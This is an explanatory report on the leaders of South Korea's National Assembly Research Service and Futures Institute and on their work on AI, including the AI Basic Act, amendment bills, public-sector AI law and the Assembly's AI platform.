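# South Korea's National Assembly Research Service and National Assembly Futures Institute: Their Leaders and Their Work on AI

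## The two institutions and the people who lead them

The National Assembly Research Service (국회입법조사처, or NARS) and the National Assembly Futures Institute (국회미래연구원) are research bodies attached to South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly. The Research Service dates from 2007 and analyses law and policy for members. The Futures Institute opened in May 2018 and studies long-term change and national strategy. Neither can introduce or vote on bills, so any influence they have on the country's AI laws comes through legislators who read their work or ask them questions. The Speaker chooses the head of each body, with the consent of a parliamentary committee.

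### What each body does

The Research Service is the Assembly's only research arm that covers all state affairs, according to its former chief Kim Ha-joong in *Chief's Message*. It gives members information for making laws and overseeing the executive. Its functions include responding to matters that committees or members refer to it, researching legislation and policy, analyzing legislative trends abroad, and helping members' own research groups, according to the National Assembly Research Service's *NARS NEWS Letter* (2021).

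Much of this work is not meant for the public. A member or committee sends a request, and the service's researchers investigate and reply to whoever asked. Staff now use AI on the internal network for these replies, according to the ZDNet Korea article *국가AI전략위, 국회 AI 전환 추진…문서 개방·의정지원 협력 논의* (김, 2026). Confidentiality is one of the service's stated principles, along with expertise and nonpartisanship.

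The service also publishes research on subjects it chooses itself. Its short reports appear in *Issues and Perspectives* (이슈와 논점), a series in which a named researcher addresses one current question. The National Assembly Research Service's *NEWS Letter* (2023) lists one by Hur Suk-jae on the regulation of election polls, and its *NEWS Letter* (2024) has one on labelling AI-generated content so that people can identify deepfakes.

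Several years ago, Kim counted more than 65,000 requests that the service had answered and 2,634 reports that it had published, or about 25 answers for every report. The published reports on AI are therefore probably a small part of what the service has told members about the subject, and they may not be typical.

The Futures Institute looks further ahead than the Research Service and was set up for a different reason. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and long-range plans tend to change direction with each new administration. In *National Foresight in Korea*, Heo and Seo (2019) gave this as the main reason for putting a futures institute in parliament. Foresight is the structured study of possible futures, using methods such as scenarios, expert panels and scans for emerging issues. Government ministries had done most of this work in South Korea, and Heo and Seo thought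 it had narrowed to planning for economic growth.

The Assembly first tried an alternative in 2001, when it set up a special committee on future strategy. The committee had no power to review or approve bills, and its membership kept changing. Legislators proposed a permanent institute in 2014, and the Assembly passed the founding Act in November 2017. Heo and Seo call the result the first dedicated futures institute that any legislature has created within itself.

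The Assembly funds the institute, whose job is to analyse future changes and derive medium- and long-term national strategies from them. The institute also follows emerging technologies and their social effects, according to EPTA's *National Assembly Futures Institute (NAFI)*. It joined EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, as an associate member in October 2019.

### How the heads get their posts

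The Speaker chooses a candidate to lead each institution and asks for the consent of the House Steering Committee, which handles the Assembly's own organisation. If the committee agrees, the Speaker appoints the candidate and hands over a letter or certificate.

Lee Kwan-hu (also written Kwan Hu Lee) is the current chief of the Research Service. On 19 November 2024, the National Assembly Steering Committee approved his appointment by 20 votes to 1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Steering Committee Approves Appointment Proposal for Legislation Research Office Chief*. The committee voted by secret ballot, as the National Assembly Act requires. Speaker Woo Won-shik appointed him on 20 November, and he was inaugurated the next day.

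His two predecessors were appointed in the same way. The committee approved Kim Man-heum on 4 November 2020, and Speaker Park Byeong-seug appointed him on 9 November. The committee approved Park Sang-chul on 7 April 2023, and Speaker Kim Jin-pyo appointed him the same day.

The Futures Institute's first president, Park Jin, was appointed the same way. Yang Seung-ryong of the legal news site LawFact reported that the request for consent was submitted in April 2018. The committee approved it on 21 May, and Speaker Chung Sye-kyun appointed Park the same day, a week before the institute opened. Chung also appointed Kim Jun-ki, a former head of the Assembly's Budget Office, as the institute's auditor.

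None of these accounts gives a fixed term of office, and the Research Service's chiefs were appointed at irregular intervals. Kim Man-heum's appointment and Park Sang-chul's were 29 months apart, and Park's and Lee's were 19 months apart. Each of the three took office under a different Speaker, but three cases are too few to show that a new Speaker brings a new chief, and Lee has stayed on after the Speaker who chose him left that post.

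### Lee Kwan-hu and his predecessors

Lee is the tenth chief and the youngest so far, having taken over at 48. According to the National Assembly Research Service's announcement of his appointment, he has worked in both universities and government. He took his first two degrees in political science at Sogang University in Seoul and his doctorate at the University of London. He was a researcher at Sogang and at the Gyeongnam Institute, and from 2023 taught at Konkuk University's Sang-huh College. In between, he was chief policy adviser to the Minister of the Interior and Safety and a secretary for speeches and communication in the Prime Minister's Secretariat.

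He told the Steering Committee that he was a political scientist who had studied representative democracy and had worked in legislative, executive and local government. He was still chief on 4 December 2026, when he discussed the use of AI in parliament with Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, as 김 reported.

Kim Man-heum, the eighth chief, is also a political scientist. He studied at Seoul National University and taught and researched elections and political parties there and at the Catholic University of Korea. According to the National Assembly Research Service's notice of his appointment, he also served on the National Human Rights Commission and a commission that draws electoral boundaries, and worked as a broadcast commentator and anchor.

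Park Sang-chul, the ninth chief, trained as a lawyer. According to the National Assembly Research Service's *Park Sang Chul Appointed as the 9th Chief of the NARS* (2023), he had taught at Kyonggi University since 1998 and had chaired a task force on constitutional reform. None of the three has a degree in a technical field, so the detail in the service's AI reports presumably comes from the researchers who sign them.

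### Kim Ki-sik and the Futures Institute

Park Jin, the institute's first president, is an economist with a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania. He came from the KDI School, the graduate school of the state-funded Korea Development Institute, and had earlier run a research centre on public institutions.

Kim Ki-sik (also written Kim Kisik) held the presidency by April 2025, when, as The Asia Business Daily reported, he gave the presentation at a launch ceremony that Speaker Woo and about 20 legislators attended. He was still president on 22 April 2026, when he spoke at a forum on AI talent covered in The Asia Business Daily's *Shunning Science and Engineering While Aiming for AI Leadership?*

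Six weeks later the Assembly changed Speakers. The parties had agreed to hold the election on 5 June, with Cho Jeong-sik as the Democratic Party's nominee (Korea Inter-Parliamentary Exchange Center, 2026). By 8 June Cho was in office and naming a chief of staff and four senior secretaries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Speaker Cho Jeong-sik Appoints Taewoong Kang, Yongsan District Committee Head*. In July Cho filled two senior posts in the Secretariat, the Assembly's administrative arm, according to 신 (2026), in *조정식 의장, 국회 입법차장 정명호·사무차장 김상수 임명*. Neither round of appointments involved the two research bodies. Lee stayed on at the Research Service, but it is unconfirmed whether Kim has stayed on at the Futures Institute.

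### What a head controls, and what protects neutrality

The chief influences how the Research Service works. For example, in March 2021, under Kim Man-heum, the service appointed ten outside experts on parliament and legislation to look for medium- and long-term improvements, according to its *NARS Holds ‘NARS Organizational Diagnosis Committee’ Appointment Ceremony*. The service also has an advisory committee that responds to the chief's requests.

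Influence over the conclusions of a particular report is much harder to establish. Researchers sign the reports, so a reader can see who made an argument and compare it with that person's other work. But the reader cannot tell from the signature who chose the subject or approved the text, and the researchers work in an organisation that the chief runs.

The main formal check on the Speaker is the Steering Committee's consent, which stops a Speaker from acting alone. It would be a weaker check on a party that had both a committee majority and its own candidate. Because the ballot is secret, Lee's 20 to 1 vote does not show how each party voted.

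The Assembly Library has the same arrangement. Under Article 4 of its Act, the Speaker appoints and dismisses the chief librarian with the committee's consent, as Kim Myung-hoon reported in the Korean Law Daily. Woo, a Speaker from the Democratic Party, appointed Hwang Jung-geun, a lawyer who had headed the ethics committee of the rival People Power Party and sought a seat in parliament. So a Speaker does not always choose someone from his own side, though Hwang is still a partisan figure.

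The Assembly's Budget Office, another neighbouring body, is under the Speaker's control, but Article 2 of the statute published by the National Assembly Budget Office (2021) requires respect for its independence in carrying out its functions. That clause covers only the Budget Office. The Research Service describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and Speaker Park Byeong-seug told Kim Man-heum on his appointment that "it is important to take an objective view." These are statements of intent, so their effect depends on whether people follow them.

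The Futures Institute looks somewhat more exposed to political pressure. EPTA describes it as under the Speaker's direct supervision. Heo and Seo, who favoured placing it in parliament, conceded that political bargaining there could taint its work. They argued that a futures unit inside the government would be worse, since it answers to one president and tends to lose its direction when that president leaves. That seems right, but a Speaker's tenure is shorter than a president's. The better evidence of either body's independence is its conduct, such as the Research Service's willingness to publish criticism of AI legislation.

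### The AI Basic Act in outline

Much of that criticism concerns the AI Basic Act, in full the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Creation of a Foundation for Trust. The Assembly passed it in December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. Amending Acts followed on 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026.

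The title mentions both development and trust, but the contents lean towards development. In the official headings from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the chapter on technology and industry has seventeen articles, including ones on training data, start-ups, skilled workers and data centres. The chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten, and only some of those ten put duties on companies. Counting headings is a crude measure, since one binding duty can matter more than several promises of support.

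*AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종), explains that the duties in the AI Basic Act fall on "AI businesses", meaning companies that develop and provide AI and companies that build products or services on AI from others. People who only use those products have no obligations under the law.

High-impact AI means systems that may seriously affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights in specified areas such as hiring and loan screening. A business must check in advance whether its product is high-impact and can ask the science minister to confirm. If it is, the business needs plans for managing risk, explaining the system and protecting users. It must also put people in charge of oversight, publish their names and contact details, and keep records of its safety measures for five years. It may also carry out an AI impact assessment, a review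 of how the system could affect people's basic rights. As a commercial incentive, public bodies are to give priority to products that have been assessed.

Businesses offering high-impact or generative AI must tell users beforehand that AI is involved, and they must label generative AI output. A machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a label that users can clearly recognise. The rules exempt cases where the use of AI is obvious and tools that a company uses only internally. A business that fails to give advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won, while one that omits a label receives a corrective order.

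Safety duties for the most powerful models apply only when a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), uses the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on basic rights. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the minister. Large foreign providers with no office in South Korea must appoint a local agent.

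The science ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines under these rules, running until January 2027 at the earliest. Until it ends, officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

Article 7 of the Act deals with the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential committee that coordinates AI policy across the government. Both research bodies work with it. The Futures Institute co-hosted the April 2026 talent forum with the committee, and the Research Service asked for the committee's help connecting parliament to national AI computing resources at the December meeting with Ha. The committee is part of the executive branch, which the Research Service also helps members oversee.

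## The Research Service's legal analysis of the AI Basic Act and other AI laws

When researchers at the Research Service analyse an AI law, they first check its text for missing duties, terms too vague to apply, and details that no minister has the authority to fill in. They then propose a remedy, such as new wording for the statute.

That authority matters because South Korean Acts tend to use general terms and leave the detail to a presidential decree or a minister's notice. A ministry can issue binding detail only where an Act authorises it. Otherwise, each agency has to decide for itself what a vague term means. Article 3 of the AI Basic Act, for example, protects "AI-vulnerable groups", meaning people who have difficulty using AI products. The science ministry's draft decree of May 2026 defined these groups. According to Shin & Kim, it added job seekers, women whose careers had been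 interrupted, employees of small and medium-sized firms outside the capital region, and farmers and fishers.

### Kim In-tae on AI in public administration

In August 2026 Kim In-tae, a legislative researcher at the service, published a report in *Issues and Perspectives* on a law about AI in government (인공지능데이터행정법, roughly the AI and Data Administration Act), which is separate from the AI Basic Act. A January 2026 amendment created the law by extending an older statute on government data to cover AI, and it took effect on 28 August.

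이나연 (2026) described the law and Kim In-tae's findings in the ZDNet Korea article *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정…책임은 누가 지나*. The law lets several public bodies adopt and use AI jointly, and it extends the government's shared data platform to cover AI. It introduces ethics standards and an AI impact assessment for the public sector. Each body's chief data officer becomes a chief officer for AI and data, who oversees training data and AI risks. A public body that uses AI to make policy or reach a decision keeps final authority and responsibility.

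Kim In-tae argued that a legal basis for using AI would not by itself improve public services. One weakness is that the law still lets each agency decide whether to register data on the shared platform, so the platform may never hold enough data. Kim In-tae proposed making registration the default and listing the exceptions in the statute, which would give agency heads less discretion.

Training data has a similar problem. The law requires "adequate" quality but neither defines the term nor authorises anyone to define it, so standards could vary between agencies. Kim In-tae proposed putting the basic principles of quality control in the statute and having the Minister of the Interior and Safety publish detailed standards. Both remedies closely match the problem, and lawmakers could adopt either with a short amendment.

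The impact assessment is harder to fix. It has wide exemptions and concentrates on the period before an agency starts using a system. The law does not set up continuing checks for errors or bias after that. For decisions that seriously affect people's rights or duties, Kim In-tae wanted the statute to provide a procedure for a human to review and correct the AI's judgment, and to let people object and ask for reconsideration.

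Those procedures would help someone who receives a bad decision and knows to challenge it. They would be much less useful against an error that shows up only across thousands of cases, such as a system wrongly rejecting slightly more applicants from one region. Regular monitoring could catch that kind of error. 이나연 reports no proposal for narrowing the exemptions.

Kim In-tae also found it unclear who is responsible at each stage, from collecting data to running the AI. If the public body is responsible for the final decision, citizens know where to complain, but it is still unclear which office should have noticed a faulty dataset. The law also doesn't set up cooperation between the departments that handle cybersecurity and data protection. Kim proposes giving the council of chief AI and data officers a stronger role in coordinating across government. That could help agencies work together,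 but it would do less to divide responsibility within each agency.

Some of these problems predate the law. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed the earlier rules in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a report for the digital-rights groups Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. Government guidelines on online services mentioned rights to object and to demand an explanation, but agencies only had to "strive" to guarantee them. In April 2021 the interior ministry drafted a guide for officials that recommended monitoring AI systems for malfunctions once they were running. The ministry had not adopted it by the end of 2024.

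The Personal Information Protection Act has a firmer rule, which lets people refuse a decision or demand an explanation when a fully automated system has used their personal information and the result significantly affects them. But the rule does not cover decisions that an official makes with advice from AI, which is presumably how many public bodies use it. Kim In-tae's proposal, as 이나연 describes it, would cover more people because it applies to any decision with serious effects on rights or duties.

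This kind of analysis can establish what a law requires and leaves out, but it is weaker on what agencies will do, especially here, because Kim In-tae wrote before the law took effect. Some agencies may share their data voluntarily. The older statute also left registration to each agency, so records of what agencies registered under it would test the prediction fairly directly.

### Labelling, copyright and the AI Basic Act

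The service has also published on how to label AI-generated content and whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work.

The National Assembly Research Service's December 2024 newsletter listed *Legislative Proposals to Identify AI Deepfakes by Labeling AI-generated Content*, a report by Jung Joonhwa of the Service's science, media and telecommunications team. The title makes Jung's general position clear, but the details of the proposals are unconfirmed. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act the same month, so the timing is too close to show whether the report affected the Act's labelling rules.

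Those rules now apply to a wide range of businesses. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*) gives the example of an online shop that uses another company's language model in its customer-service chatbot. The shop has to tell customers they are dealing with AI. The European Union began applying similar transparency duties on 2 August 2026, so many exporters need to label their output in any case.

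In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) discusses Grok, the chatbot from the American company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The labels required by the AI Basic Act would help viewers of those pictures but would not protect the victims. A separate law on sexual violence addresses the harm to victims by making it a crime to create such images with the intention of distributing them. Legislators who want to deal with deepfakes therefore need both kinds of law.

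Baek Ji-yeon, of the education and culture team, wrote *Policy Challenges for Resolving Copyright Issues Related to AI Data Training*, which the National Assembly Research Service dates to 13 November 2025. As with Jung's report, the specific recommendations are unconfirmed. Copyright in training data concerns what a developer may copy before an AI system exists, so it falls largely outside the AI Basic Act's duties on businesses, which deal with what a system does and how a company manages it.

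It is also unconfirmed what the service has published on other parts of the AI Basic Act, including high-impact AI, the most powerful models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), or how its yearly guide to parliamentary audit issues treats the Act. Its position on the Act as a whole is therefore uncertain.

### Two outside critics

Critics outside parliament disagree about whether the AI Basic Act regulates too much or too little. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, thinks the regulation is too blunt, while Jinbonet thinks the protections are too weak.

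ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, written before the Act took effect, approves of the national strategy and much of the support for industry. It first objects to the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that makes predictions or recommendations with some degree of autonomy. ITIF argues that this could include a statistical model in a spreadsheet, and wants the definition limited to machine-learning systems whose parameters neither the provider nor the user knows.

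ITIF also objects to the computing threshold for safety duties, because it considers the amount of computing used in training a poor guide to risk. It wants the government's AI safety institute to test models after their release, track failures and publish the findings. For high-impact AI, it wants each ministry to set measurable results for systems in its own field, instead of the self-assessments and paperwork that the Act requires. It would replace compulsory labels with laws against particular harms and voluntary standards for tracing where content came from, because watermarks are easy to break and may give people a false sense of security.

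Some evidence suggests that businesses find the Act difficult. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, which Seungmin Helen Lee cites, 98% of 101 South Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The survey came a month before the Act took effect, so it measures preparation more than the lasting burden of compliance, and the government has since suspended most fines. But complaints about vague rules have continued. In July 2026, six months after the Act took effect, companies were still unhappy with the criteria for high-impact AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

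Jinbonet's criticisms are nearly the reverse. Chang and colleagues point out that the Act bans no uses of AI, and they find its high-impact category too narrow and its penalties too small. They also object that it gives people harmed by AI systems too few rights and remedies, and that it exempts AI for defence and national security. The Act's maximum fine is worth about $20,000, which a large company could treat as a minor expense, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million.

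ITIF says the law's definition of an AI system is too broad, and Jinbonet says the high-impact category within it is too narrow. Both could be right if the law covers a lot of harmless software and still misses some dangerous uses. They do disagree about duties that apply before anyone has been hurt. ITIF thinks such duties mostly produce paperwork, so it prefers testing systems in use and punishing specific harms. Jinbonet wants limits and rights in place beforehand, particularly in the public sector, where people cannot switch to another provider.

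The Research Service's reports partly agree with each side. Jung's support for labelling conflicts with ITIF's proposal to abolish compulsory labels. Kim In-tae's concern about monitoring AI after launch is close to ITIF's case for testing systems in use, while the proposed right to object resembles what Jinbonet wants. Kim In-tae was writing about public bodies, though, and may not think private companies should have the same duties.

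### The 2026 bills and the question of influence

Pressure to revise the AI Basic Act began before it took effect. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for debating amendments straight away, partly because the Assembly had written the law before anyone fully understood how industries would use AI.

Members then introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The table shows the eight described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

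| Lead sponsor | Date | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | 25 June | Businesses set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems |
| Lee Hoon-ki (Democratic Party) | 26 June | Developers may use training data that is not personal information |
| Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | 8 July | No label for simple editing, such as colour correction |
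| Chae Hyun-il (Democratic Party) | 21 July | Public bodies review security before using AI, control access and prevent data leaks |
| Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party) | 26 July | Developers add machine-readable labels, and service providers add labels that users can see |
| Kim Seong-won (People Power Party) | 3 August | The state designates and manages models that threaten national security or public safety |
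| Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive Party) | not given | High-impact AI includes systems that assign work or manage staff |
| not given | not given | Children and teenagers count as an AI-vulnerable group |

Kim Woo-young's bill would reduce the burden on business, while Jeon's would extend the high-impact category, which was one of Jinbonet's requests. Lee Hoon-ki's bill is close to Baek's subject, since a novel or a photograph may contain no personal information and still be under copyright. 안 describes Lee's bill as filling a gap around the Personal Information Protection Act but does not explain how it would affect copyright. By 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee, and the other two were still open for public comment.

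A more ambitious bill followed on 2 September. 김미정 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*, reports that Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other members proposed a separate law on AI in public services and people's rights. It would give everyone the right to have an AI judgment explained, to object and have it reconsidered, and to seek a remedy for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections.

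The close similarity between Cha's bill and Kim In-tae's proposal for human review and a right to object is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the bill. Rights to object and to an explanation were already in the government's guidelines, and Jinbonet had criticised the lack of remedies in February 2025. The bill came 11 days after ZDNet Korea covered Kim's proposal, but it also creates a presidential committee, regional centres and a three-year national plan, so it probably took longer than that to write.

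The case is weaker still for the summer bills. Most date from June and July, before Kim In-tae's report, and all amend a different law. The two labelling bills deal with Jung's subject, but so would almost any bill responding to companies' complaints about the labelling rules.

The best public evidence that the Research Service influenced these bills would be a citation in the statement of reasons that accompanies each one. Neither 안 nor 김미정 mentions the service in connection with any of the bills, but both were writing short news articles and could easily have left out a citation. It is unconfirmed whether the statements cite the service, so its influence on the bills is neither established nor ruled out. Even checking every statement could miss some influence, because the service answers members' questions in confidence and a sponsor may have used one of those answers.

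Default registration of government data, with the exceptions listed in the statute, would be a better test of the report's influence than a right to object. Many people have called for a right to object, but probably far fewer have suggested default registration with statutory exceptions. If a member introduced an amendment proposing this, Kim In-tae's report would be a likely source.

Kim In-tae's approach suits the government's current plans. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should prefer amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws to writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. 조벼리 (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* that the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, wanted the law to be predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. Kim In-tae's remedies would all fit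 into an existing statute, whereas Cha's bill would create a new one. The decision is guidance for ministries, so Assembly members can still pass Cha's bill.

The committee made an exception for defence and security, which will get their own law. That could address one of Jinbonet's complaints, depending on how strict it is. ITIF had argued that the committee should not direct regulation at all, because ministries know more about their own fields.

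The Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission is preparing a new law to protect users of AI services. 서효빈 (2026) described the proposal in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* after a forum on 30 November. An AI agent would have to check with its user before doing anything important. If it acted without checking and caused harm, the law would presume that the company was at fault. A lawyer at the forum said that families suing over a death linked to a chatbot currently struggle to prove either negligence or causation.

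Industry representatives at the forum worried that the proposal would overlap with the AI Basic Act, and one suggested trying voluntary rules first. Kwon Eun-jeong, the law professor who led the research behind the proposal, agreed that the overlap needed careful drafting, but argued that scattered laws would burden companies and still fail to protect users. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member, hosted the event with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, which is separate from the Research Service. Legislators working on AI have several such sources of advice, so it is harder to trace any one bill to the Research Service.

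## The Research Service on national AI strategy and on AI in parliament

South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China. The Research Service has advised legislators on how to pursue that goal, partly by comparing South Korea's arrangements with those of other governments. It also uses AI in its own work, so it can discuss AI in parliament from experience.

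### Demand as well as supply

In 2025 the service published a report whose title translates as *Ambidextrous Strategy for Advancing to the Top Three Global AI Powers*. "Ambidextrous" presumably refers to supply and demand. A supply strategy funds research, computing power and training in the hope that companies will build good products. According to the Asia Business Daily, the service also wanted a demand strategy so that those products would have customers.

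It recommended that public bodies reorganise their work around AI first (officials call this AX, for AI transformation), so that private companies could try it with more confidence. It also suggested that the government offer financial incentives to companies that use AI, such as paying part of their bills for AI services or sharing the cost of introducing AI in manufacturing.

The service still saw a need for industrial clusters and for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. It called for more data centres and a bigger power grid to run them. It wanted people from technology, ethics, law and the humanities to help build a public consensus on AI's technical limitations. Because the domestic market is limited, it also proposed building a larger AI ecosystem with France, Central Asia and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc.

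The Asia Business Daily mentions those countries as partners but does not say which ones the report used for comparison, or on what measures. South Korea's position depends heavily on the measure. The policy paper *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책* (장지연) counts one notable South Korean AI model in 2024, against 40 American and 15 Chinese ones. South Korean private investment in AI was $1.3 billion, about one-eightieth of the American figure. But 28% of South Korean firms with at least ten employees had adopted AI, the highest rate in the OECD, and 51.8% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, about twice the American share. South Korea has since gained some ground on models. *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권보경, 2026) cites five notable South Korean models from Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

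These figures complicate the argument for a demand strategy, since South Korean firms already seem keen to use AI. But the benefits may be uneven. At a May 2026 roundtable described by 박 (2026), in *[AI 정책 좌담회]중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*, experts wanted AI growth to spread beyond large companies and memory chips to small and medium-sized firms. A subsidy aimed at smaller firms would address that problem better than one open to everyone.

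Firms may also be buying foreign AI. A subsidy for using AI does little for South Korean developers if the recipient spends it on an American model, and the recommendation as reported does not address this. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes a later government project that does. The project, "AI for All", launched in July 2026 and helps cover the cost of chips and of running models, but requires at least 80% of the models to be domestic.

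Demand was still a concern at the end of 2026. On 2 December the Assembly approved a 2027 budget of 29.7 trillion won for the science ministry, and 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* reported that the country's AI budget was the largest so far. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reported that people in industry and universities asked the government in response to lead in creating early demand. They argued that the 9.4 trillion won for AI would help domestic companies grow only if someone bought the companies' products.

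Having public bodies adopt AI first would expose citizens to early mistakes, and Kim In-tae later found that the law on public-sector AI did not provide for continuing checks for errors. The service's advice about demand for AI therefore depends on its advice about safeguards.

The report probably did not put demand for AI on the government's agenda. The national tasks that the government set in September 2025 already included becoming the country that uses AI best and creating a public-sector market for it (김돈정, 2026, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*). That month, the National AI Strategy Committee also set out twelve areas for what became the government's AI action plan for 2026–2028, including AI transformation in industry, the public sector and the regions. The report may have helped legislators press for or refine these plans, but there is no public evidence either way.

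### A say over AI budgets

After a government reorganisation took effect on 1 October 2025, the service separately suggested giving the National AI Strategy Committee the authority to offer opinions on how the government allocates and adjusts budgets for developing and commercialising AI. It thought the committee might need influence over money as well as policy. President Lee Jae-myung had created a senior post for AI in his office, taken the chair of the committee himself and raised the science minister to deputy prime minister.

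A presidential decree had widened the committee's role a month earlier, on 4 September. According to Shin & Kim, the committee's new tasks were to set a national vision and long-term strategy, coordinate policies and projects between ministries, and check that ministries carry them out. The committee already dealt with strategy for research and investment, so it could help decide what the country should invest in and later check the results. But none of the listed powers covers the stage in between, when ministries ask for money. An opinion at that stage could reveal that two ministries were planning the same project, or that nobody had funded a priority.

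Officials could ignore the committee's opinion. They would be less likely to ignore it while the president chairs the committee, but a president who cares about AI can already press ministries through his own office. The formal power to give opinions would probably matter most under a later president who is less interested in AI.

The service based the proposal on a comparison with other countries, but the Asia Business Daily does not name them. Foreign cases can show that an arrangement is workable and what rules it needs, but they are much weaker evidence that it causes success. The United States and China have large home markets and far more private investment than South Korea, so they would probably lead on many measures however they organised their committees. Political systems also differ, and in South Korea each new president can change a body whose powers rest on a decree. A comparison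 would be more persuasive if it followed countries of similar size before and after they gave an AI body a say over budgets.

Whether anything came of the proposal is unconfirmed. The Act of 20 January 2026 amending the AI Basic Act came soon after it, but whether that Act covers budgets is unconfirmed. None of the amendment bills that 안 described in August 2026 would give the committee this authority.

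By August 2026 the government was dividing the work differently. The presidential office would coordinate ministries, the committee would handle long-term strategy, and the science ministry would carry out policy, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. Advice on budgets might then fit better in the presidential office.

The service was probably right about the underlying problem. In October 2026 Lee Hae-min, the president's senior secretary for AI, said that barriers between ministries still slowed good policies, as 박 (2026) reported in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*. But better coordination from the presidential office might solve that problem without new budget authority.

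### The National Assembly's AI platform

The Assembly launched its own generative AI system in April 2026. Samsung SDS, the technology company that built it, calls it the AI-Powered Parliamentary Support Platform. About 5,000 people at the Assembly and its affiliated bodies, including members and their aides, can use it. It combines parliamentary records with public and academic data from 320 organisations.

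The platform has a chatbot that answers questions about policy and the Assembly's work, drafts documents and summarises meeting minutes. A search service finds material by meaning, so users do not need to guess a document's exact words. Another service recommends similar bills or clauses. An aide writing a bill on AI labels, for example, could use it to look for earlier attempts and compare their wording.

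The system runs on servers in the Assembly Secretariat's data centre. The servers have no outside connection, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Ushers in the Era of 'AI National Assembly'*. Samsung SDS also supplied a language model specialised for the Assembly and designed the system to base its answers on identifiable sources such as minutes and reports.

Another company, the South Korean software firm Hancom (2025), announced in March 2025 that it had won the contract for the first phase and would supply its own search and drafting tools. Neither company mentions the other in its announcement. They may have worked together, but how they divided the project is unconfirmed. The project has three phases and runs through 2027, so the version that opened in April is an early one.

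The Assembly Library has a separate project called NAIL, short for National Assembly AI Library. *국회AI도서관(NAIL)* (황, 2026) describes chief librarian Hwang Jung-geun's plan for AI agents that use the library's collections and let people search by conversation. NAIL is meant for the public, while the Samsung SDS platform serves people who work in and around parliament.

### How well the tools work

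It is unclear whether the Research Service's staff use the Assembly's platform or a different system when they use AI to answer members' requests. It is also unclear whether AI mainly finds material or drafts parts of the replies. Drafted text would need much closer checking.

Neither the platform nor the service's own use of AI appears to have a published measure of accuracy or time saved. Samsung SDS describes the platform's answers as reliable because they come from verified sources, but gives no error rate. Sources make an answer easier to check, but the system could still misread a genuine document or miss the most important one. The risk is greater for the service's confidential replies, because outsiders never see them and cannot point out mistakes.

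The executive branch has a similar tool. In July 2026 three government bodies began a trial of an AI legal assistant that all central and local officials can use to review statutes and court decisions. Shin & Kim say its answers count only as interim review material, not as final legal judgments. It is unconfirmed whether the Research Service has a similar rule.

The service could test its AI tools without revealing any member's question. Some researchers could answer a sample of old requests with AI while others answer them without it, and specialists could then grade the replies without knowing which ones used AI. Any comparison of time would have to include checking the AI's work, since a fast draft saves little if it takes hours to correct. The service could publish the overall results and keep the replies private.

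### The meeting of 4 December 2026

Lee Kwan-hu discussed the next steps with Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, on 4 December 2026. The heads of the committee's groups on security and on AI in the public sector also attended. 김 reported proposals from both sides but no timetable or budget.

Many of the Assembly's documents are in HWP, the file format of a South Korean word processor. The committee suggested moving to HWPX, a newer version that software can read more easily. It also suggested a standard structure and standard metadata (details such as a document's date, author and subject), so that an AI system could reliably distinguish a bill's text from the attached statement of reasons.

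The two sides also discussed offering the service's reports for bulk download and through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Outside researchers could then compare all the published reports with the text of later bills, which would help show how much influence the reports have.

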